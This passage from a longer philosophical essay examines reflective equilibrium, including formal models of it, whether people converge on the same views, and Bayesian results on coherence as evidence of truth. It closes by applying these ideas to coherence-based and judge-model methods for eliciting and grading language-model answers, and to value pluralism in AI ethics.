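Rawls also distinguished two versions of the method. In one, a person considers only principles that nearly fit what she already thinks, and uses them to correct small inconsistencies in her judgments. In the other, she considers every plausible set of principles and the philosophical arguments for each, which may change her outlook radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy needs the second version, but doubted that anyone could complete it.

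Norman Daniels developed this second version, wide reflective equilibrium, in 1979 by adding background theories, such as a theory of what a person is or of how societies work. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) stresses that these theories need support from their own fields, such as psychology or economics. It gives the example of research on framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers. Such research might lower someone's confidence in a moral judgement. Similarly, if psychologists found that grief makes people overestimate what the dying wanted from them, the woman would have a reason, independent of her other moral views, to distrust her sense of being bound. Without such outside evidence, her principles might only summarise her prejudices.

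### The steps in order

DeGrazia and Millum, in *Methodology*, a chapter of a book on medical ethics, set out a version that people can follow:

1. Collect the judgements people already make about cases and principles, and set aside the unreliable ones. Someone who is having an affair, for instance, has an interest in concluding that adultery is not wrong.
2. Propose principles that would account for the judgements that remain.
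3. Look for conflicts, if necessary by inventing new cases.
4. Decide which side of each conflict to give up.
5. Repeat until the principles and judgements fit.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. DeGrazia and Millum discuss the principle that a person acts involuntarily if something external causes her to act. If somebody offers her reasonable pay for tutoring and she agrees, the offer causes her to act, yet she plainly acts voluntarily. They expect most people to give up the principle because people are confident about the case, similar counterexamples would keep turning up, and the principle already looked oversimplified. But elsewhere in the book they reject common views about how people may treat animals, in order to keep the principle that the well-being of every sentient creature matters.

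Many different theories fit the same finite set of cases, so even consistent judgements don't determine which theory to choose. DeGrazia and Millum therefore also compare theories by how plausible their principles are in themselves, how many cases they settle and how simple they are. They add that few theorists have asked whether simplicity should count as much in ethics as in science.

### A formal model

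Critics have long complained that words such as "coherence" and "equilibrium" are only metaphors, and that the method permits too much to be useful. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* by building a version that a computer can run.

Their model begins with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contain a hidden contradiction, but never a sentence together with its own negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The person has three aims:

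- **Account:** the content of the theory should match her commitments.
- **Systematicity:** the theory should derive much from few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** she should keep the commitments with which she began. New ones cost nothing.

The model scores each aim, with 1 as the best possible score. Let N be the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Then:

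The formula A = 1 − (d/N)² measures how well a theory accounts for a person's commitments. In it, d increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person does not accept.

A theory's systematicity is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of its principles and m is the number of sentences in its content.

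Faithfulness: F = 1 − (g/N)², where g is the number of starting commitments that she has given up.

The achievement function combines them as a weighted sum, Z = aA + sS + fF, in which the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The person first picks the theory with the highest Z given her commitments, then picks the commitments with the highest Z given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything. Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always ends. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination has a higher Z and her theory implies exactly her commitments.

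### The house in numbers

These formulas can be applied to the promise about the house. Suppose the woman starts with four judgements. She must return a book, as she promised a neighbour. She must go to a wedding, as she promised a friend. She must deliver a letter, as she promised her father before he died. And she may sell the house, because her father wanted her to be secure and keeping it would ruin her. She has not yet accepted any principle, but three are on the list:

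- **The strict rule:** people must keep every promise.
- **The rule for the living:** people must keep their promises to the living.
- **The rule for the dead:** a promise to someone who has died binds if, and only if, keeping it serves the purpose of the promise.

The list has seven sentences, so N = 7. The strict rule gives the answers she wants about the book, the wedding and the letter, but implies that she must keep the house. The other two rules together give all four of her answers.

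At the first step she compares theories. The strict rule contradicts one of her judgements, which adds 1 to d. It also implies three things she has not accepted: the strict rule itself, the rule for the living and the denial of the rule for the dead. These add 0.9, so A = 1 − (1.9/7)² = 0.926, and S = 1 because there is only one principle. The pair of rules contradicts nothing but also implies three things she has not accepted, so A = 1 − (0.9/7)² = 0.983. Because it has two principles and a content of seven sentences, S = 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980. She has given up nothing yet, so F = 1 for both. Her choice now depends on the weights:

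| Weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Z for the strict rule | Z for the pair of rules | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.963 | 0.988 | She may sell |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.982 | She must keep the house |

With the first set of weights, she adopts the pair of rules, keeps all four judgements and stops at a Z of 0.996. With the second, she adopts the strict rule. Z is then 0.996 if she still thinks she may sell the house and 0.998 if she accepts that she must keep it, so she gives up the judgement that she may sell. Both end points are full equilibria. She began with the same judgements and made no mistake in either case, but she concludes that she may sell the house in the first and that she must keep it in the second.

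The process can also miss the best result. Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their own examples. With these weights, the woman chooses the pair of rules at the first step and stops at a score of 0.989. The strict rule together with an obligation to keep the house would score 0.998, but she never reaches that combination because she changes only one side at a time. This was uncommon in their simulations, where 95% of the end points from 500 random sets of commitments were the best available.

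A better principle can matter more than the weights. Suppose the woman thinks of a fourth principle, that any promise binds if and only if keeping it serves its purpose. This principle implies all four of her judgements, so she can reach a perfect score of 1 under any weights. But she could also seem to simplify her theory by joining two rules with "and" and counting them as one. Beisbart and colleagues reply that whoever draws up the list of principles should leave out such complicated ones. So someone has to judge what counts as a single principle before the computer can start.

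Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. They note that the last option could make the method seem arbitrary. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* addresses the longstanding objection that people who use the method cling too closely to the views they started with. In the model, how closely they keep to those views depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

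In the model, the weights stay fixed once the process has begun. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI training. Developers can train a model on a reward that combines several moral objectives, and its behaviour will reflect how heavily each is weighted. This resembles reflective equilibrium, but the training only optimises an objective that someone has already specified, whereas people using reflective equilibrium also revise the principles and judgements themselves.

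### Whether people converge

Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. He suspected that a person's starting judgements, or the route she takes, might affect where she ends up. Andreas Freivogel has since tested this with the formal model by generating 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences. For each set, Freivogel chose two random lists of starting commitments, to represent two people thinking about the same topic separately.

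Roughly half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. But when two people each had a single full equilibrium, it was the same one in only 27% of cases. The share of these pairs who could combine their commitments without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, though about a sixth of the pairs that began compatible ended up contradicting each other.

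Freivogel also tested the objection that the method can justify anything, by starting from every possible list of commitments in 30 of these random topics. In a typical topic, 870 different starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria, so the process eliminates most combinations of views. But in all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. For a grader, the method may therefore rule out a whole set of views as badly organised, but it might not rule out any single verdict. For example, "she may sell" and "she must keep the house" can both survive, as parts of different sets of views.

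Baumgaertner and Lassiter are more pessimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). They thought it unrealistic for a person to consider all the cases at once, so their simulated people consider them one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she may ignore the intuition, choose a different model case, change the limit or come back to the case later.

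In groups of ten people who began with different rules, nearly everyone ended in a different equilibrium. Groups that began with the same rule also tended to split, and having more intuitions made this worse, because each clash between an intuition and the rule gave people another chance to respond differently. Groups did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when their members had the same starting rule, the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same view of which features mattered most and the same number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much.

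The two models differ too much for a direct comparison. In Freivogel's model, people can reconsider any commitment. Baumgaertner and Lassiter do not let anyone reverse a verdict on a case she has already classified, which guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium but also makes early differences permanent. Results vary even within Freivogel's family of models. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions and found that their behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw any general conclusion about which version performs best.

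The simulated people also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree as much as they do because their members influence one another. Judges follow precedents, for example, and teachers tell students which reading of a case most experts accept. Such influence could make people agree without giving them better reasons, so that agreement would be weak evidence for (P3).

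### Revision and drift

Hemlines also rise and fall, and after each change people may find that their taste and their wardrobe fit together again. A defender of (P2) needs a way to tell a revision from this kind of drift. Reflective equilibrium gives three signs of a revision: someone can state the conflict that prompted it, give a reason for giving up one side rather than the other, and say what was lost in the change.

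Suppose the woman gradually stops thinking about her promise and one day notices that it no longer troubles her. This counts as drift because she never found anything wrong with her standard. If she decides instead that following the strict rule would defeat the purpose of the promise, she can state the conflict and explain why she gives up the rule.

A stated reason may still be a bad one, as with Delta's redefinitions of "polyhedron" in Lakatos's dialogue. After the tutoring example, someone could save the principle about involuntary action by adding "unless they want a tutoring job", but DeGrazia and Millum call this repair ad hoc. They prefer to say that a person acts involuntarily when something external causes her to act and she does not endorse it. They can test this definition on further cases.

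The formal model always measures loss of faithfulness against the commitments a person began with. Someone who excuses herself from a few more promises every year may see little difference from one year to the next, but she can't overlook the total change when she compares her current commitments with her original list. The formula squares the number of commitments she has given up, so giving up four counts as sixteen times the loss of giving up one. She may still have good reason to accept that loss.

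Sellars's remark that inquirers can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once, explains why these marks are available. To say that the strict rule conflicts with her judgement about the house, the woman has to keep the judgement fixed while she examines the rule. Later she can question the judgement, perhaps because selling would suit her, but then she has to keep something else fixed. The model's alternating steps follow this pattern. If she questioned everything at once, she could not identify a conflict and would have no reason to prefer one new outlook to another.

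Sellars was writing about empirical knowledge, where observation keeps supplying new claims that inquirers did not choose. In ethics, such claims have to come mostly from new cases and background theories. A revision that has all three marks satisfies (P2), but it may not improve the standard, since whether coherence is any reason to trust the result is a separate question.

### A rule of drama

Baumberger and Brun report that philosophers appeal to reflective equilibrium in every branch of the subject, not only in ethics, and Beisbart and colleagues list the fine arts among its possible topics. A good test from the history of criticism is the rule that a play's events should fit into about a day and happen in one location, known as the unities of time and place. Critics of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries developed this rule from Aristotle's remarks on tragedy.

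Shakespeare mostly ignored the rule. *Antony and Cleopatra* moves between Alexandria and Rome, and sixteen years pass in the middle of *The Winter's Tale*. A critic who accepted the rule and also thought these plays excellent had to resolve a conflict, much like the woman with the house.

Samuel Johnson resolved it in the preface to his 1765 edition of Shakespeare by giving up the rule. Its defenders had argued that spectators who believe they are in Alexandria cannot believe, a few minutes later, that they are in Rome. Johnson replied that spectators never believe they are in Alexandria, because they know throughout that they are watching actors on a stage. He kept the demand for unity of action, which requires the events to form a connected whole, because his objection did not apply to it.

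His argument counts as a revision because he stated the conflict, gave a reason for dropping the rule and admitted that he was opposing weighty authorities. In Daniels's terms, the reason comes from a background theory, since it concerns the psychology of audiences and does not assume that Shakespeare's plays are good. It should therefore trouble even a critic such as Voltaire, who thought *Hamlet* barbarous. To keep the unities, Voltaire would need a better argument for them, such as that confining a play to one room and one day makes it more intense. Critics can test this narrower principle by asking whether Racine's tragedies gain from such confinement and whether *King Lear* suffers without it.

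Johnson and Voltaire could carry on this argument even though they disagreed about what makes a play good. Brun argues in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that reflective equilibrium can explain how people defend rival accounts of a contested concept without talking past each other. Both critics are trying to fit an account of drama to plays and audiences that they can discuss together.

So the method works on at least one aesthetic criterion, but there is reason to expect it to produce less agreement in criticism than in ethics. Freivogel attributes much of the convergence in the simulations to systematicity, the preference for deriving much from a few principles. A moral theorist has some reason to want this, because people need guidance in new cases. It is less clear why a critic should want one principle to cover both *Hamlet* and a farce, and writers sometimes succeed by breaking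 a rule that served earlier writers well. A critic who gives systematicity little weight can keep more of her judgements about particular works, but she also loses much of what would bring her views closer to those of other critics.

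## Whether coherence is a reason to trust a standard

When the woman gives up the strict rule about promises because it clashes with her judgement about the house, her beliefs fit together better. Premise (P3) is that a revision can improve a standard and not merely change it. A defender of (P3) therefore has to explain why a better fit is a reason to think her new standard is better, since she may only have made her mistaken beliefs more consistent. Ye's essay, *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, allows for progress that does not approach any fixed truth, but something must still distinguish that progress from mere change.

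### Bad starting points

Richard Brandt complained in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles people's moral prejudices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Coherence can spread credibility from some beliefs to others, but it cannot create any.
2. Observations have some credibility of their own. A moral conviction has none merely because somebody holds it firmly.
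3. So making moral convictions coherent gives nobody a reason to trust them.

Brandt asked why one coherent set of fictions should be thought better than another.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make a similar point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). A man might be convinced, calmly and with nothing to gain, that morality requires people to kill at random from time to time. If he finds principles that fit this judgement and adjusts his other beliefs to match, he can follow the method without a mistake and still reach an absurd result.

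Kelly and McGrath also think that Rawls's filter against self-interested judgements can remove good ones. T. R. Edward quotes their counterexample, a person of colour who judges that nobody should receive lesser consideration for being a person of colour. Her own interests are at stake, but she could reasonably give this judgement great weight. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt respond by dropping the filter, because they think the method is stronger if people let doubtful judgements in and examine them along with everything else. Dropping the filter allows her judgement in, but it doesn't help exclude the killer's.

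The usual reply to Brandt is that considered judgements have initial credibility. If someone is still convinced of something after careful thought, that counts a little in its favour, and her other beliefs can add to this support or cancel it. Norman Daniels argued that Brandt demands more support for considered judgements than people ever had for observations. They trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain why eyes are reliable, and the explanation itself relied on observations. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgement somewhere. Brandt hoped to avoid this by asking what people would want once they had fully taken in the facts, but somebody still has to judge that those wants are what matters.

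This is a good answer to the claim that moral convictions count for nothing, but a weaker one to Kelly and McGrath, because their killer is convinced too. A defender of the method can say that the killer will struggle to explain why chance should turn killing into a duty, or why nobody may kill him. But if none of his other beliefs conflict with this conviction, the method gives him no way to correct it, and other people can call him wrong only by relying on their own judgements. So coherence can improve a standard only when the judgements behind it are already better than guesses.

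### Many coherent end points

Suppose the woman's brother thinks the matter through as carefully as she does and concludes that she must keep the house. His outlook is as coherent as hers, but the two contradict each other, so at most one is right. Coherence does not favour either, so the coherence of her outlook is not much of a reason to think she is right. If there were five equally coherent outlooks, each contradicted the other four, and nothing else favoured any of them, each would have at most a one in five chance of being right. Freivogel's simulations suggest that such cases are common.

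One reply is to widen the equilibrium to include background theories, such as those of psychology, which will rule out some outlooks. But the brother and sister could agree about all the psychology and still weigh loyalty differently.

Another reply is that several end points are good, since an outlook can improve without there being a single best one. If the brother and sister have each dropped a principle that condemned things they could not believe were wrong, each may have improved their outlook, and both would still reject an answer that implied promises never matter. A grader could then treat the verdicts that all the good outlooks share as settled, and mark everything else on the quality of the reasoning.

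It is hard to say whose outlooks count. When Freivogel allowed every possible starting point, no sentence was in every equilibrium. People will have common ground only if they first exclude starting points like the killer's, and they can't do that by coherence alone. Coherence may even mislead them, if the philosopher Matthieu Queloz is right that truths about value need not form a tidy system.

### What evolution did to the starting points

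Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to distrust everyone's starting points. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things matter regardless of anyone's attitudes.

1. Natural selection has strongly shaped what people value. Those who felt they had reason to feed their children and return favours left more descendants than those who did not.
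2. Either this process had some connection with independent truths about value, or it had none.
3. If it had none, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
4. If there was a connection, it was presumably that people who could perceive the truths survived better. But there is a simpler explanation. Caring for one's children spreads one's genes whether or not there is an independent truth that one ought to care for them.
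5. So realists cannot explain why anyone should trust the judgements from which moral thinking begins.

Reflection does not obviously help, because people can only test a value against their other values, which natural selection also shaped. Darwin supposed that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Philosophers in such a society might have built a perfectly coherent moral system that included this duty.

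Some realists dispute step 4. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that all three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed, and that the idea is less implausible than most philosophers assume.

David Enoch argues differently, without assuming that our ancestors perceived moral truths. If survival is generally good, then selection pushed people towards judgements that are often correct, because it favoured judgements that helped them survive. Critics answer that "survival is good" is one of the judgements under suspicion. Enoch's defenders can reply that we cannot check our values without relying on some of them, just as nobody can check her eyesight without looking at something. His argument shows that realism is compatible with evolution, but it would not persuade someone who began with no trust in her values.

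A third response is that the argument proves too much, because evolution also shaped people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common reply that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which seems crazy. In later work, Street accepted that conclusion and gave up realism about both.

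Her own alternative is constructivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values once they have corrected their errors of fact and logic. Coherence with the rest of their values then makes a standard right for them, rather than being evidence that it is right, so no lucky coincidence is needed to explain how they could know that it is. (P3) is also true on this view. If the woman cares more about what her father wanted for her than about the exact wording of her promise, she improves her standard by dropping the strict rule.

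Under constructivism, a person can still be wrong about what her own values imply. A grader could therefore mark an answer by how well it works out those implications, and a flattering answer might do badly. A drawback is that the random killer's standard may be right for him. Street accepts this kind of result. In her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who cared above all about torturing people would have reason to do it, although the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. The sceptic about (P3) can accept this too, since she has already agreed that a sermon may be good by Calvinist standards.

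### What agreement is worth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes a coherence theory of truth, on which a belief is true because it belongs to a coherent system, from a coherence theory of justification, on which belonging to such a system only justifies a person in holding the belief. Constructivism resembles the coherence theory of truth. If moral truth is independent of us, coherence can help us find it only if coherence is a sign of truth. Philosophers have tested this idea with probability theory, using the case of witnesses whose reports agree.

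Suppose a claim has a 0.1 probability of being true, and each witness reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. One witness will report 80 of the true ones and 270 of the false ones, so a claim she reports has a probability of 80/350, or about 0.23, of being true. A second witness, who has not spoken to the first, will confirm 64 of those 80 and 81 of those 270, so a claim both report has a probability of 64/145, or about 0.44. If the second witness simply copies the first, she confirms all 350 and the probability stays at 0.23.

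| Reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One witness | 0.23 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.44 |
| Five independent witnesses | 0.94 |
| Two witnesses, the second copying half the time | 0.29 |
| Two witnesses, the second always copying | 0.23 |

The same arithmetic illustrates Brandt's complaint. Suppose the witnesses are as likely to report a false claim as a true one. The probability then stays at 0.1 however many of them agree, and (P3) would have the same problem if selection had no connection with moral truth. But even very slight initial credibility can be enough. If witnesses report true claims with probability 0.33 and false ones with probability 0.30, it takes 24 independent reports to make the claim more likely than not. A person's moral convictions, however, are hardly independent of one another, and the woman may have learned all of hers from her father.

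It is tempting to conclude that, with credible and independent witnesses, a more coherent story is always likelier to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even if one compares only stories that were equally probable at the outset and come from equally reliable witnesses. A small example shows why. Three witnesses each report a different claim, and the three claims make up a story. Before anyone speaks, the probabilities for two such stories are:

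| | All three claims true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Story B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Let x be the probability that a witness reports a false claim, divided by the probability that she reports a true one. For the witnesses above, x = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Each false claim makes the full set of reports less likely by this factor. After all three reports, the probability that the whole story is true is therefore

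a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where a₀ is the initial probability that no claim is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. This gives 0.47 for Story A and 0.44 for Story B. With better witnesses, who report a false claim with a probability of only 0.08, x falls to 0.1, and the result is 0.83 for Story A and 0.92 for Story B. The order has reversed.

But a story's coherence depends on its claims, not on who reports them. If a measure ranks Story A as more coherent, the better witnesses are a counterexample, because with them Story B is likelier; if it ranks Story B higher, the weaker witnesses are a counterexample, because with them Story A is likelier. If it ranks the two equally, it can't show which is likelier.

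In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson reaches the same conclusion by a different proof and finds the two results logically unrelated. He also describes an emerging consensus that coherence is not evidence of truth unless each source is credible on its own and the sources are independent of one another.

Not everyone accepts the pessimistic reading. Meijs and Douven (2007) look for ways around both proofs, which are meant to cover every possible definition of coherence. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, disputes the common inference that each report must support a claim by itself before their agreement can support it. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* observes that the results threaten coherentism only if justified beliefs must be more likely to be true, which a coherentist could deny. That denial is little help to a grader, who wants to know whether the more coherent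 answer is better.

Agreement keeps its ordinary value under these proofs, so two independent witnesses are still better than one. But the proofs rule out a general rule that whichever of two moral outlooks scores higher for coherence is more likely to be true.

### Models as witnesses

Developers sometimes ask several judge models the same question and treat their agreement as support for the answer. Suppose five models all give the answer that the woman may sell. If the models were independent and as reliable as the witnesses in the first table, the probability that the answer is right would rise from 0.1 to 0.94.

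The models are unlikely to be independent, because they learned from many of the same books and web pages, and developers train some models on the output of others. Perhaps most of that text assumes that a person's own security comes before her duties to her family. Five models that absorbed this assumption would agree whether or not it is true, and the right figure would be much closer to 0.23. A developer can't tell from the agreement alone whether the models are independent. The developer would learn more from one adviser whose moral education came from somewhere else, or from reading the models' reasons to see whether they all depend on the same premise.

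The problem also arises within a single model. If its answers to a thousand moral questions fit together, that may be because they are right, or because they all come from one body of text with one outlook.

### A trial of coherence as a grading signal

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried using coherence in place of an answer key. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The model has to label a list of claims as true or false, and nobody tells it which labels are correct. The program looks for the set of labels D with the highest score on

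U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is mutual predictability. For each claim in turn, the program hides the label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D), and Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

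Four claims illustrate the score: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Consistency requires labelling one claim in each pair "true". If a model has learned something about harmlessness, it can predict "honesty" and "correct code" from each other more easily than any other pair of answers, so the labelling that favours those two scores highest.

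Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label the model finds likeliest in view of the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

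The program can relabel a claim later, so early mistakes need not last. As in reflective equilibrium, each judgement has to fit the others. But no one states a principle, and the program changes labels without giving a reason that a critic could examine.

The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected an error and repeated the work with the answers deleted from the files. The table shows how accurate Llama models became after training on labels from different sources.

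| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

In the last row, the reference labels came from single crowd workers, and the test compared the models with the majority verdict of four people. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and correct labels both scored about 80%, while five human annotators scored 60%.

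Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it did as well as an assistant trained on the company's own human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on maths and code. The model that scored them was based on Claude 4 Opus and closely related to both assistants, so its scores are not an independent assessment.

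ICM failed a test that its inventors designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A person who had not been told about the preference would have failed too, so the weakness is not peculiar to machines. The result shows that coherence can bring out a standard only if it is already salient to the model, meaning that the model readily draws on it when given the task. If critics revised their view of what makes a good opening for the ferry story, making a model's old judgements more coherent would not reveal the change.

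### Later tests of the method

It is less clear that coherence explains the high scores. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) found that methods needing much less computation came close on several of the same tasks. For choosing the better reply, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correct ones. For that task and the maths problems, training the model on its own first guesses, with the contradictions removed, was nearly enough. In the discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one person who had tried to replicate ICM agreed that consistency appeared to matter much more than expected.

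The test of misconceptions also leaked information about the correct labels. The program had information about which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could give away several others. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code with the original settings, accuracy on the replies rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

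*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. In the paper's example, people choose sauces for burgers and for fries. Ketchup is the most popular choice for fries, at 35%, but the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, because 30% of people choose it and no other combination is that common. The information in coherence therefore comes from the model's training text, which makes some sets of answers more likely than others.

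They also ask whether the method might settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the training text already makes most of these improbable, and that people usually expose false ideologies when they find that the ideologies clash with something new. Their example is slavery, which clashed with the idea of universal human rights. But a slaveholder could restore coherence by denying that the rights were universal, and some did. It was harder to keep denying this after hearing from people who had escaped slavery, because their testimony was independent of what slaveholders had been telling one another.

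Coherence can still be useful to a weak judge. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones to hard maths problems, then gave both to a very small model. The small model preferred the deceptive solutions when it rated them directly, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. In another experiment, a small model improved from 25% to 36% on school maths over 40 rounds of making its answers cohere. The best scores reached during each run averaged 46%, so pushing further for coherence had made some runs less accurate.

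Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice, it matched the reference answers at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second collection, it raised one model's score on common-sense cases from 67% to 96%. It did worst on comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes are, where the same model's score rose only from 49% to 60%.

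These scores measure agreement with crowds. The first collection explicitly records what participants thought, not what is right. The second excludes ambiguous cases, for example by requiring four of five people to agree, and would probably have excluded the question about the house. So the experiment shows that a model can recover a moral consensus by coherence alone, which is useful, but it cannot show that coherence improves on that consensus.

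Coherence may also pick out the wrong standard. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no labels. ICM needed too much compute to include, so they used a related but less demanding method, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They gave the models political statements and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In the maths problems, adding a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Political leaning and a character's approval are both consistent ways to sort a list, and they were apparently more salient to the models than truth.

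In a final experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with typically liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. They wanted confident scores for the maths and scores near the middle for the politics. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but none gave much more confident scores to the maths than to the politics. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial. Each side's political claims have many thoughtful opponents, and a developer would need some reason besides the model's confidence to mark either side wrong, though a realist may object that some of these claims deserve confident scores.

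## Ethics: conflicting values and the testing of moral answers

Coherence helps people find correct answers only where the truths of a subject support one another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that moral truths support one another much less than truths about geography do, and that ethics will therefore be harder for AI models. He is responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in an interview that truths form a relatively simple web that lies do not fit into.

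### Queloz's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion with two parts:

1. In some subjects the truths are systematic. They are consistent, and they also support one another, so people can infer some of them from others.
2. In such a subject, a model that has learned from incomplete and partly false text can in principle use this support to fill gaps and correct errors.
3. Truths about value are at least partly unsystematic.
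4. Where values conflict, somebody has to judge which matters more in the case at hand, and that judgement falls to the person who has to act.
5. So models have less to reason from in ethics, and more is left to human agency.

Queloz illustrates the first two premises with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains exactly one cross, which is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. Someone who knows this can work out, without being told, that the cross is not in the right-hand column. The same support can expose errors. A detective may at first believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, but their story will probably eventually conflict with something she has established for herself.

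Queloz relies on value pluralism for the third premise. This is the view that there are several distinct values, which can conflict and have no common unit of measurement. Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams defended it against the idea that all good things fit together. Utilitarians, for example, usually hold that only well-being or the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself, so any apparent conflict can be settled by adding up how much of it each option produces. Pluralists think that truthfulness and kindness, or liberty and equality, can conflict even within one person's outlook, and that no general rule ranks them. Thomas Nagel gave a reason why ethics might differ from science in this respect. Scientists and historians are trying to describe a single world, so their claims have to fit together, but beliefs about value are not part of that attempt.

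Queloz adds that people inherited their values from many traditions, which mixed haphazardly, and that anyone who thinks the result is a tidy system should explain how it became tidy.

### Conflicts of belief and conflicts of value

A traveller who believes that Paris is west of Prague, and then reads that it is east of Prague, has evidence that one of the claims is false. She should be less sure of both until she finds out which. She then drops the false claim and has no reason to miss it.

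The woman with the house believes that she ought to keep her word to her father and that she ought to protect her own security. In her case, finding out that she cannot do both is no evidence that either belief is mistaken. She has to decide which matters more here. On Queloz's account, if she sells, the belief she overruled survives as regret and may lead her to make amends, perhaps by offering the house to her brother first.

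This limits premise (P2), that people revise their standards for reasons, mainly to restore coherence. If pluralists are right, some conflicts between values are not a reason to revise them, and a person who revised their standards to remove such conflicts would have a more coherent but less accurate outlook. A developer who filtered moral training data for consistency could make the same mistake.

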